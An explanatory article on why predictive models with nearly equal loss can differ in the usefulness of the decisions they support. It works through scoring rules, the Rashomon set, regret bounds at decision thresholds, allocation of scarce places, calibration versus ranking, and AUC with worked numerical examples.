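# Why a Small Loss Tolerance Does Not Guarantee Equal Usefulness in Deployment

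## Loss, loss tolerance and deployment utility

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a patient will be chronically ill next year. Developers judge a model mainly by its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what happened. The people who use the model care about its deployment utility, which is the value of the decisions they make with it. For example, a hospital with 250 places in a care programme wants those places to go to patients who need them. Many models can reach almost the same loss on the same data. They are not necessarily equally useful, because several steps lie between a prediction and its consequences, but developers often treat them as interchangeable.

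### How a loss scores a prediction

For a yes-or-no outcome, the model returns a probability p that the event happens. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared loss, or Brier score, is (p − y)². Cross-entropy, or the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.8 probability of chronic illness. If the patient falls ill, the Brier score is 0.04 and the cross-entropy is 0.223 nats. If the patient stays well, the Brier score is 0.64 and the cross-entropy is 1.609 nats. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. If the model predicts 0.99 and the patient stays well, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the cross-entropy is 4.6 nats and has no maximum. A model's loss on a data set is the average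 loss over all the cases in it.

Both losses are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Both therefore rank the true probabilities first, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Every real model is an imperfect forecaster, so which models count as nearly the best depends on the loss.

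Even the best possible model can have a loss above zero. If 30% of patients with identical records fall ill, a model that gives each of them a 0.3 probability of illness is exactly right but still has an average log loss of 0.611 nats. Theorists therefore often use excess loss, which is a model's expected loss minus that of the true conditional probabilities.

Brier proposed the squared score at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The paper begins with a standing objection to forecast verification, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. Brier's score addressed a related problem, that forecasters shade their probabilities to suit the scoring system. In his example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time scores 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for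 no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2.) The lower score reflects real skill, but it does not measure how much the forecasts are worth to a user such as a farmer.

The data on which developers compute a loss matter as much as the formula. *Methodology* (Sheldon, 2014), a set of university lecture slides, describes the standard scheme. Developers fit models on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and keep the test set in a "vault" until the end, when they use it only to estimate how the chosen model will do on new cases. The best score among many models is partly due to luck, so a developer who picks the model with the lowest test error will underestimate that model's true error, sometimes substantially. Generalisation error is a model's expected loss on new cases, and the generalisation gap is the difference between that and its loss on the data used to fit or choose it.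 The scheme assumes that new cases come from the same source as the existing data.

### Loss tolerance and the Rashomon set

Differences in measured loss can be too small to mean anything, so researchers set a loss tolerance, ε: the amount by which a model's loss may exceed that of a reference model and still count as near-optimal. The reference model f₀ is usually the one with the lowest loss. Given a class of models H and a data set D, the Rashomon set contains every model within the tolerance:

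R_ε(f₀) = { f in H : L(f; D) ≤ L(f₀; D) + ε }

If the reference loss is 0.280 nats and ε = 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with a loss of at most 0.290 nats.

The argument for a tolerance above zero assumes that training loss is an imperfect guide to performance in deployment. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) point out in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that a model with slightly higher training error than the best model may outperform it in deployment, so a small difference in training error is not a good reason to rule a model out. Their version of the set uses the error rate instead of cross-entropy, and they warn that models near the optimum on one measure may differ significantly from models near the optimum on another.

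The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to the same incident tell very different stories. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he gave the example of choosing the best linear regression with five variables out of thirty. There are about 140,000 possible combinations, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error, yet each implies that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

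Breiman worried about explanations. Once people began using predictions to decide loans and bail, it became more pressing that near-optimal models can disagree about individual people, which Marx and colleagues named predictive multiplicity. Their smallest example has 100 data points and four linear classifiers. Each classifier gets 75 points right, yet any two of them disagree on 50. They cannot disagree on more, because two yes-or-no classifiers disagree only where one of them is wrong, and each makes 25 errors. In general, the share of conflicting predictions cannot exceed ε plus twice the reference model's error rate, so more conflict is possible when the best model is less accurate.

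On real data, models with nearly equal accuracy can give different predictions for many people. Using the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, where the task is to predict reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that contradicted its predictions for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was chosen. Models that give the same yes-or-no answers can still differ in their risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) describes two such models, one of which puts a particular case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. In a hospital that ranks patients by risk, a difference that large could greatly change a patient's position.

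### Why there are so many near-optimal models

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) sorts the causes of this multiplicity partly by whether more data would remove them. Scarce data is the cause that more data would remove. Models of different real quality can have the same measured loss in a small sample, but the range of models with indistinguishable losses narrows as the sample grows.

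Noise, meaning that cases with identical records have different outcomes, indirectly increases the fraction of models that are close to the optimum. It makes the loss vary more from one sample to the next. Complex models then do much worse on new cases than on the cases they were trained on, so developers move to a simpler class of models, in which that fraction is larger. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked out this mechanism in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe it again in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. For the COMPAS data, Parikh reports that an exhaustive search found more than 1,000 small decision trees within 1% of the best.

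More data of the same kind does not remove other causes. One is that a neural network has many local minima with nearly equal loss, each at different weights. Another is that the records may lack the one variable that would distinguish two rival models. Parikh also includes underspecification, where models with equal held-out scores behave differently elsewhere.

The rest comes from the training procedure and the people who run it. Random starting weights, the order of the data, when training stops and the choice of features can each lead to a different member of the set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) faults much of the formal literature for holding the data set and model class fixed, which leaves out the choices developers make while collecting and processing data. Fixing the random seed would not remove all the randomness. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the sample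 is itself a random draw, so the full procedure of collecting data and fitting a model is random even when the fitting is deterministic.

When models are complex, nobody can list every near-optimal one. Researchers instead study the near-optimal models that their training runs reach, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the empirical Rashomon set. Any spread in predictions or utility measured across this set may miss more extreme models outside it.

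Rudin and colleagues think that most real tabular data sets have large Rashomon sets, but add that it is easy to construct cases where the set is tiny. Labels that follow a complicated rule without noise tend to give small sets. Rudin and colleagues and Parikh seem to disagree about problems whose classes lie far apart, where the former describe a large Rashomon effect and Parikh describes reduced multiplicity. Both are probably right, because many models succeed on such problems and mostly make the same predictions for individual cases.

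### From predictions to places

In an example from Sheldon's lecture, a postal service pays one dollar each time its classifier confuses a 4 with a 9. The number of errors equals the number of dollars paid, so loss and utility are the same quantity. This no longer holds when places are scarce. An institution with k places for n people cannot act on each prediction separately, because giving one person a place leaves one fewer for the others.

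*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms used here. An allocation assigns k places to k of the n people, and the selection rate is k/n. Each person is either qualified or not, but the decision-maker does not know which when assigning the places. If k′ of the selected people turn out to be qualified, the utility of the allocation is k′/k, the share of places that went to qualified people. This measure assumes that every qualified person gains equally from a place, a simplification the paper acknowledges. Top-k selection, the usual rule, gives the places to the k people with the highest predictions.

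If ten candidates, six of them qualified, compete for five places, an allocation that picks four qualified people and one unqualified person has a utility of 0.8. There are 60 such allocations, because there are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified candidates and 4 ways to choose one of the four unqualified. The number grows quickly with size. For 25 places among 100 people, half of them qualified, about 2 × 10¹⁹ allocations place exactly 21 qualified people. Two models can therefore select quite different people and do equally well, so disagreement about individuals does not by itself show a difference in utility.

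A model's loss reaches its utility by this path:

1. Developers choose a model with a low average loss on past cases.
2. The model gives each new candidate a predicted probability.
3. The probabilities put the candidates in an order.
4. A selection rule, a person or both decide who gets the k places.
5. Some of the selected people turn out to be qualified, and their share of the places is the utility.

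Jain and colleagues set a second tolerance, Δ, which applies to the utility of the allocation rather than to the model's loss. If the reference model's allocation selects k′₀ qualified people, an allocation counts as near-equal in utility when it selects at least k′₀ − Δ. In the ten-person example, Δ = 1 admits any allocation with three or more qualified people.

| | Loss tolerance ε | Utility tolerance Δ |
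|---|---|---|
| Unit | Nats per case, if the loss is cross-entropy | Qualified people (divide by k for a share of places) |
| Data | Training or validation cases with known outcomes | New candidates whose qualification is still unknown |
| Point on the path | After prediction | After ordering, selection and outcome |

A given change in loss does not correspond to a fixed change in utility. Utility depends only on who gets the places, whereas cross-entropy averages over every case, including people so far from the cut-off that no plausible change in their prediction would win or lose them a place.

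### The claim, and how far it reaches

Jain and colleagues state that membership of the Rashomon set at tolerance ε "does not guarantee" an allocation within Δ of the reference utility. Developers compute the loss without limiting the number of places, so it does not measure how well a model fills k places. Performance on the training or validation data may also not carry over to the candidates who actually apply (the generalisation gap). And institutions can turn the same predictions into different decisions, for instance by using a lottery or a human reviewer.

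A model whose loss is too high for the Rashomon set can still produce a good allocation if a knowledgeable person corrects its uncertain cases, or if its probabilities are far too high or too low but still rank the right people at the top.

The paper argues for this in one paragraph, without a theorem, but a small invented example proves it. A thousand candidates compete for a single place. One model gives its two highest probabilities, 0.51 to a qualified candidate and 0.49 to an unqualified one. Another model swaps these two probabilities and agrees with the first about everybody else. The swap adds 0.04 nats to the loss on each of the two candidates, so the average loss over the thousand rises by 0.00008 nats, far less than any commonly used tolerance. But the place now goes to the unqualified candidate, so utility falls from 1 to 0. The generalisation gap does not contribute to this fall,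 because the loss and the utility are measured on the same thousand people.

With 250 places and the same pair on either side of the cut-off, the swap would leave one fewer qualified person among the 250 selected, lowering utility by 0.004. One exception is enough to show that equal utility isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the gap is usually large. The usual size of the gap depends on how many people change places near the cut-off and how they differ in qualification. It can be very small. In the hospital simulations of Jain and colleagues, four ways of generating near-optimal models gave average utilities within about 0.01 of one another.

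## What a small loss difference can and cannot promise about decisions

Near-equal loss limits how much utility a model can lose, but it does not guarantee equal utility. For a single yes-or-no decision, the limit takes only a few lines to derive. It is loose for most real data and becomes useless when very few places are available.

### Acting above a threshold

Suppose a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 9. If a patient's true probability of cancer is η, a biopsy does 1 − η units of harm on average and skipping it does 9η, so the biopsy is the better choice when η is above 0.1. In general, the threshold t is the harm of a needless action divided by the sum of the two harms. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace this rule to Pauker and Kassirer's medical papers of 1975 and 1980. They also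 cite an American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline that recommends considering drug treatment when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%.

Doctors do not know η, so they act when the predicted probability p exceeds t. Rescale the two harms so that they add up to 1. A needless action then costs t and a missed one costs 1 − t. Acting costs t(1 − η) on average, not acting costs (1 − t)η, and the difference between the two is t − η. The regret on a case is therefore:

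regret = |η − t| if t lies between η and p, and 0 otherwise

If a patient's true probability η is 0.05 and the threshold t is 0.1, a prediction p of 0.15 leads to a needless biopsy and a regret of 0.05. A prediction of 0.60 is much further from the truth but has the same regret, and a prediction of 0.09 has none. Regret occurs only when t lies between η and p, so the regret on a case never exceeds |η − p|, the gap between the true and predicted probabilities.

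Loss limits the size of this gap. On a case with true probability η, the excess cross-entropy of the prediction p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − p))

By Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least 2(η − p)², so the gap is at most √(KL/2). By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Together they give a bound for a whole population:

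mean regret ≤ mean |η − p| ≤ √(excess loss / 2)

With an excess loss of 0.01 nats, mean regret is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. In the biopsy example the two harms add up to 10 units, so the limit is about 0.7 units per patient, not much less than the harm of a needless biopsy.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, derived the tightest possible bound on regret for any given threshold. The worst case is a prediction that falls just on the wrong side of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the simple bound is already almost tight. If everyone's true probability is 0.43 and a model gives everyone a little over 0.5, the excess loss is 0.0098 nats and the regret is 0.07 on every case. At a threshold of 0.1, the tightest bound for 0.01 nats is about 0.045. At the breast cancer guideline's threshold of 1.66%, it is about 0.021, which is larger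 than the threshold itself. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats, a model could therefore place a whole population of women with a true risk of nearly 3.8% just under the threshold.

The bound falls only with the square root of the excess loss, so guaranteeing a mean regret below 0.01 requires an excess loss below 0.0002 nats. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that the square-root rate is exact for the smooth losses commonly used to train neural networks, including cross-entropy, when the target is the ordinary error rate. Piecewise-linear losses, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, have a linear rate, but a model trained on the hinge loss does not estimate probabilities.

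### The reference model's own shortfall

The bound uses the excess loss over the true probabilities, whereas developers count the tolerance ε from the best model they have found. That model has an excess loss of its own, s. A model in the Rashomon set can therefore have an excess loss of up to ε + s:

mean regret ≤ √((ε + s) / 2)

If s is 0.05 nats, a tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.17 instead of 0.07. Reducing the tolerance to zero lowers the bound only to 0.16.

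Developers usually can't measure s. A reference loss of 0.280 nats could be almost entirely noise that no model can predict, or a better model could reduce it to 0.2. Mao and colleagues split excess error in the same way, into a model's distance from the best model in its class and that best model's distance from the truth. If developers find a better model, they know s was at least as large as the improvement, but s could still be large if they don't find one.

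Two models with nearly the same loss can lead to different decisions. Suppose everybody has a true probability of 0.4 and the threshold for acting is 0.5. One model predicts 0.296 for everybody and another predicts 0.51. Their excess losses are 0.0245 and 0.0243 nats, so the second is very slightly better, but they are equivalent by any usual tolerance. People using the first model never act, which is correct, while people using the second act in every case, with a regret of 0.1 each time.

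More data may not help, because a misspecified model, one whose form cannot represent the true probabilities, falls short however much data it gets. Dominitz and Manski studied how bad the resulting decisions can be. They call the joint choice of a prediction model and a threshold the prediction-threshold problem. With the true probabilities, one person can predict and another can set the threshold that suits their own costs, with zero regret. With a misspecified model, this division of labour can fail, because the best threshold for the true probabilities may not be the best for the model's predictions.

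One study computed the size of the problem for four equally common types of patient. Each type's true probability of illness could be any multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 1, which makes 194,481 combinations. For each prediction method, the study found the combination with the highest regret, assuming unlimited data. When the harms made 0.5 the right threshold, choosing a treatment with no data had a maximum regret of 0.50. A straight line fitted by least squares still reached 0.34, and a logistic curve 0.31. Moving the threshold away from 0.5 lowered these to 0.30 and 0.26. Using the true probabilities with the wrong threshold, 0.9, had a maximum regret of 0.40.

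These are worst cases, and many of the 194,481 worlds are odd, with risk jumping up and down from one type to the next. When Dominitz and Manski allowed only worlds where risk never falls between successive types, the maximum regret was 0.08 for the straight line and 0.05 for the logistic curve. Knowing roughly how risk varies across types therefore helps a great deal, but we cannot learn this from loss alone.

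### Loss averages over every threshold

The other weakness of the bound is that a hospital typically uses one threshold, while a loss covers all of them. Mark Schervish (1989) showed that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the costs of yes-or-no decisions at every threshold from 0 to 1. Reid and Williamson trace the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. In symbols:

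loss(y, p) = ∫₀¹ cost(t) w(t) dt

Here cost(t) is the penalty for acting on the prediction p at threshold t. It is t if p reaches the threshold and the event doesn't happen, 1 − t if p is below the threshold and the event does happen, and 0 otherwise. The weight w(t) distinguishes one scoring rule from another.

If the event happens, a prediction p causes a mistake at every threshold t above p, with a loss of 1 − t. Integrating this loss from p to 1 with a constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)², the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does this calculation and leaves the logarithmic score as an exercise. For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), so the weighted loss is 1/t, and its integral from p to 1 is −ln p, the cross-entropy. The loss at each threshold depends on p only through whether p is above that threshold.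 *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate a classifier's loss using only whether each score is above a chosen threshold.

Excess loss has the same form, with regret in place of cost. If one draws a model's mean regret as a curve over all thresholds, its excess loss is the weighted area under the curve, and the regret of a particular user is the height of the curve at that user's threshold. A small area does not rule out a tall, narrow spike. (Pinsker's inequality for a yes-or-no event also follows from this picture. The weight for cross-entropy is never below 4, and 4 times the unweighted area is exactly 2(η − p)².)

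The cross-entropy weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. It grows without limit near 0 and 1, so mistakes at extreme thresholds count the most (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the view that, under the logarithmic score, giving zero probability to something merely very improbable is "an unforgivable sin". This weighting suits a screening programme that acts on a 1% risk, but the same excess loss gives less protection to a bank that rejects borrowers at a 50% risk of default.

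*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) gives a clear example with a single known threshold, t. The true probability is slightly below the threshold, at t − h, and the prediction is slightly above it, at t + h. The regret is then h, and the excess Brier score is 4h². Reducing h from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the regret tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, but cuts the excess score a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Because the ratio of regret to excess score keeps growing as h shrinks, no fixed multiple of the excess score can bound the regret at a single known threshold.

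A small excess loss can guarantee a low average regret when users' decision thresholds vary. Sharma considers a model that serves several users who weigh errors differently, and shows that their average regret is at most the excess loss times a constant, the highest ratio of the density of thresholds to the weight w(t). For cross-entropy, this constant is 1/4 if the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats limits average regret to 0.0025. If they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit is 0.0125. A developer who supplies a model to many different users can therefore rely on a small excess loss much more than any one of those users can.

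Sharma's simulations also include a case in which the models with the lower loss led to worse decisions. In each run, Sharma fitted simple logistic models to 1,500 observations whose true risk followed a curve that the models could not reproduce. The models trained on cross-entropy had an average test loss of 0.493 nats, and those trained on the Brier score had 0.500. Sharma then averaged regret over each of three distributions of thresholds and took the worst average, which was 0.0177 for the cross-entropy models and 0.0170 for the Brier models. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. When the models could represent the true risk, both kinds had a regret of about 0.0003.

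### When places are limited

When an institution has k places for n people, the number of places determines the cut-off. Utility would be highest if the places went to the k people with the highest true probabilities, but top-k selection uses the predicted probabilities. People who would be selected under both rankings don't affect the difference in utility. The lost utility comes from the people selected only because of prediction errors and the equal number they displace.

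The people who wrongly get places have predictions at least as high as the people they displace. If their true probabilities are lower, the model must have overestimated the first group, underestimated the second, or both. Over these people, the errors |η − p| must add up to at least the number of qualified people lost. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, use the same sum to bound the regret of aid programmes. The errors of all n people add up to at most n × √(excess loss / 2), so dividing by k gives:

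loss of utility per place ≤ (n/k) × √(excess loss / 2)

At a selection rate of 25%, n/k is 4, and with a loss difference of 0.01 nats, utility could fall by up to 0.28. At a selection rate of 1%, the bound is 7, which is uninformative because utility cannot fall by more than 1.

This bound is wasteful because it counts everybody's errors, although at most 2k people can be on the wrong side of the cut-off. Jacobsen and Kohli have a sharper version for allocation to whole groups such as districts. Applied to individuals and combined with Pinsker's inequality, it bounds the loss of utility per place by √((n/k) × excess loss). For an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the two bounds are:

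| Selection rate | Simple bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 7.07 | 1.00 |

Even the sharper bound is useless at 1%, and an example shows that this isn't just because the bound is loose. A thousand people compete for 10 places. Ten of them have a 0.9 probability of being qualified, another ten have 0.5, and the other 980 have 0.05. Model A predicts exactly these probabilities, so the places go to the first ten. On average nine of them are qualified, for an expected utility of 0.9.

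Model B swaps the scores of the first two groups and gives the other 980 people the same scores as Model A. The swap adds 0.368 nats of expected loss for each person in the 0.9 group and 0.511 for each person in the 0.5 group. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the increase is 0.0088 nats, which raises the loss from 0.205 to 0.214. Model B is therefore inside the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.01, but it gives all 10 places to the second group, so utility falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

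Two more models make the comparison starker. Model C gives the top twenty people the correct probabilities but gives the other 980 a probability of 0.085 instead of 0.05. Model D gives all of the top twenty about 0.7, with the 0.5 group slightly higher than the rest.

| Model | Error | Excess loss (nats) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | Swaps the 0.9 and 0.5 groups | 0.0088 | 0.5 |
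| C | Puts 980 people at 0.085 instead of 0.05 | 0.0089 | 0.9 |
| D | Puts the top twenty at about 0.7, in the wrong order | 0.0020 | 0.5 |

Model C has a very slightly higher loss than Model B, but it fills the places as well as the true probabilities would. Model D has less than a quarter of their excess loss, yet it reduces utility as much as B does. Its utility loss of 0.4 is close to the sharper bound, which allows 0.45 at an excess loss of 0.0020 nats. All four models are still far better than a lottery among the thousand people, which would have a utility of 0.063.

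### Why the actual loss is usually much smaller

Models B and D concentrate their errors on the twenty people who matter. Ordinary errors are spread over many people, most of them far from the threshold. Suppose that true probabilities range evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and that a model's estimate of each is off by 0.06, up or down at random. Its excess loss is about 0.01 nats. At a threshold of 0.5, only 7.5% of cases fall on the wrong side. Mistakes in those cases also do the least harm, because the true probabilities are within 0.06 of the threshold. The mean regret is about 0.002, roughly a thirtieth of the 0.07 bound.

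The same holds when places are limited. If this population competes for places and 25% are selected, the loss of utility per place is about 0.009, while the bound is 0.28 (0.20 in the sharper version). This loss is about the size of the differences Jain and colleagues measured in their hospital simulations.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how regret depends on distance from the decision threshold. They consider people who have the same score but different true probabilities. Suppose the score has been corrected to match the group's average true probability, and the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average is exactly at the threshold, the mean regret is between 0.01 and 0.05. If it is 0.2 away, the mean regret is at most 0.012 and may be zero. An institution that wants to know how much regret a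 model's errors cause should therefore look first at how many people have scores near the threshold, and how much the true probabilities vary among those with the same score.

Overall scores do not contain this information, and in practice they are poor predictors of how much a user gains from a better model. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six language models that detect hate speech on 14 data sets, at 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They improved the models in several ways, such as retraining the last layer, and measured how much the utility of the decisions rose. Their estimate of regret, which uses the threshold, explained 83% of the variation in the gains from retraining. The Brier score, other common performance scores and standard measures of calibration error each explained at most about 20%. Results like these are one reason to train models directly on regret.

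### How capacity changes the value of better prediction

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) finds that an institution with very few places should often spend its money on more places rather than a better model, even if scarcity makes prediction errors more dangerous. The paper studies agencies that want to find the people in greatest need, and it measures a programme's value as the share of those people it reaches. This is proportional to the share of places that go to qualified people when the number of places and the number of people in need are fixed, but not when the number of places changes.

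The prediction-access ratio compares two ways to spend money, expanding capacity and improving prediction. It is the gain in value from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equal increase in R². R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, so it is a rescaled squared loss. If the ratio is 2, extra capacity is the better purchase as long as it costs less than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

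In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of the population is in need, and there are no more places than people in need. Most such programmes work under these conditions. The ratio becomes very large when there are very few places. Better prediction helps most when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are exactly as many places as people in need.

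This is compatible with the n/k bound. Each place matters a lot, and a bad model can waste all of them. But with places for 1% of the population and 15% in need, even perfect predictions would reach only one in fifteen of the people in need.

The case study uses German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days a person would stay unemployed, and tested it on spells from 2015. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment. Their main model, a boosted-tree model built with CatBoost, had an R² of 0.15, typical for predictions of this kind.

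Using the model to screen about 10% of jobseekers reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% reached 56%. Roughly 42% and 34% of the places, respectively, went to people who stayed unemployed for over a year, compared with 15% under a random draw. To reach three quarters of the people in need, the agency would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share in need. A simulation compared screening another 10% of jobseekers with improving the model by shrinking all its errors until R² rose by 0.1. The extra capacity usually helped more when starting from the actual model, but when starting from no model at all, the better predictions helped more once the agency could screen at least 10%.

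The study assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help is harmless, so its conclusions may not carry over to surgery or detention, where that would not be true. To apply the conclusions, each agency also has to supply its own costs for places and predictions, which the study leaves out.

The rule for allocating places based on predictions can also matter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 emergency patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, holding predictive accuracy constant. Giving places to the patients with the largest expected benefit produced 18–25% more utility than serving patients above a fixed risk threshold until the places ran out, and the advantage grew as capacity shrank. Ferzana built the simulation to illustrate this point, so the percentages are not estimates for real hospitals.

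Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared their main model with a much simpler one, a four-level decision tree. The tree's R² was 5% lower, and it found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people in need, depending on how many jobseekers the agency could screen. The main model's advantage was uneven and came partly from distinguishing long spells of unemployment from even longer ones. An agency could make up for the tree's lower accuracy by screening somewhat more people, and would generally need fewer extra screenings at low capacities than at high ones.

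## Ranking and calibration

An agency that screens the top 10% of jobseekers by score would screen the same people if it halved every score, because top-k selection uses only the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves that order, so it leaves the decisions unchanged, although it can change the loss a great deal.

### Order without calibration, and calibration without order

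In the earlier example, a thousand people compete for ten places, in groups of 10, 10 and 980 with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. Suppose Model E gives these groups scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Its excess loss is about 0.49 nats, about 55 times that of Model B, which swapped the top two groups. Its total loss, 0.693 nats, is about what a model would get by giving everybody a probability of 0.5. Model E's loss is therefore far from optimal, but its ten highest scores still belong to the ten people with the highest true probabilities, so its expected utility is 0.9, the maximum possible.

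Model F has the opposite fault. It gives everybody a score of 0.063, the base rate, or average probability in the whole population. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the people who receive any given score p, a share p are qualified. Model F meets this standard, and its excess loss is only 0.030 nats, a sixteenth of Model E's. But it cannot rank people because they all get the same score, so the places are assigned by lottery and expected utility is 0.063.

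A developer can repair Model E by recalibration, which replaces each score with the fraction of people with that score who turned out to be qualified. Past outcomes would show that 90% of the people scored 0.52 were qualified, along with 50% of those scored 0.51 and 5% of those scored 0.50, so the recalibrated scores would match the true probabilities. No relabelling of Model F's scores can repair it, because they do not separate the groups.

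A perfectly calibrated model may rank people coarsely, but it cannot place a group with a lower rate of qualified people above a group with a higher rate. Model B is therefore miscalibrated, and only half of the people it scores at 0.9 are qualified. Practical checks can miss this kind of error, because developers usually sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. Model D, which scored the top twenty people at about 0.7 in the wrong order, would pass such a check. All twenty fall into one bin, and on average 14 of them are qualified, as predicted. The wrong order still lowers utility by 0.4.

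### Measures of ranking

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of qualified people who score above a cut-off against the share of unqualified people who do, as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, while Model F has an AUC of 0.5.

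Precision at k is the share of qualified people among the k people with the highest scores. Under top-k selection, it equals utility as Jain and colleagues define it.

AUC covers the whole list, so errors at the top may barely affect it. In the example of the thousand people, Model A has an AUC of 0.6083 and Model B has 0.6076. There are about 59,000 pairs of one qualified and one unqualified person, and swapping the top two groups changes the net number of correctly ranked pairs by only 40. Almost all the pairs involve people who would not get a place under either model.

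Two models can even have identical AUCs and opposite results. Suppose 100 people, 20 of them qualified, compete for ten places:

| Position in the list | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Qualified | Unqualified |
| 11–30 | Unqualified | Qualified |
| 31–40 | Qualified | Unqualified |
| 41–100 | Unqualified | Unqualified |

Model X ranks 20 unqualified people above ten of the 20 qualified ones, and Model Y ranks ten unqualified people above all 20. Both models therefore get 200 of the 1,600 pairs wrong and have an AUC of 0.875. With ten places, Model X has a utility of 1 and Model Y has a utility of 0. With 30 places, Model Y is better because it selects all 20 qualified people, while Model X selects only ten.

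*Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* (2014) expresses the difference as one between an average and a maximum. Both losses use the share of qualified people who score no higher than a given unqualified person. The loss behind AUC averages this share over all unqualified people, while the loss for accuracy at the very top takes the largest share. One unqualified person at the head of a long list barely changes the average but raises the maximum to 1, and that person gets the place if only one is available.

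A compromise is to measure the area under only part of the curve. The one-way partial AUC compares all the qualified people with only the highest-scoring unqualified ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower-Left Partial AUC*, restrict both groups, because a recommender system shows each user only a few items. For ten places, their measure takes the ten highest-scoring qualified people and the ten highest-scoring unqualified people, and counts how many of the 100 pairs are in the right order. If that number is P, the number of qualified people in the top ten, m, satisfies:

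10 − √(100 − P) ≤ m ≤ √P

Model X has P = 100, so m must be 10, and Model Y has P = 0, so m must be 0. The bounds are much looser in between. If P is 64, m can be anything from 4 to 8. Shi and colleagues also drew 10,000 random orderings of 1,000 relevant and 50,000 irrelevant items. The correlation between their measure and the share of relevant items near the top was highest, above 0.8, when they restricted both groups. Real models do not order items at random, so the correlation might differ in practice.

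Developers who know k could use precision at k, but it depends on only k people. If each of ten selected people has a 0.9 chance of being qualified, precision at 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from chance alone, which is enough to hide a real difference between two good models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends precision at k when the number of places is known and AUC when it varies from one deployment to another. For separate decisions with an uncertain threshold, it recommends the Brier score or log loss.

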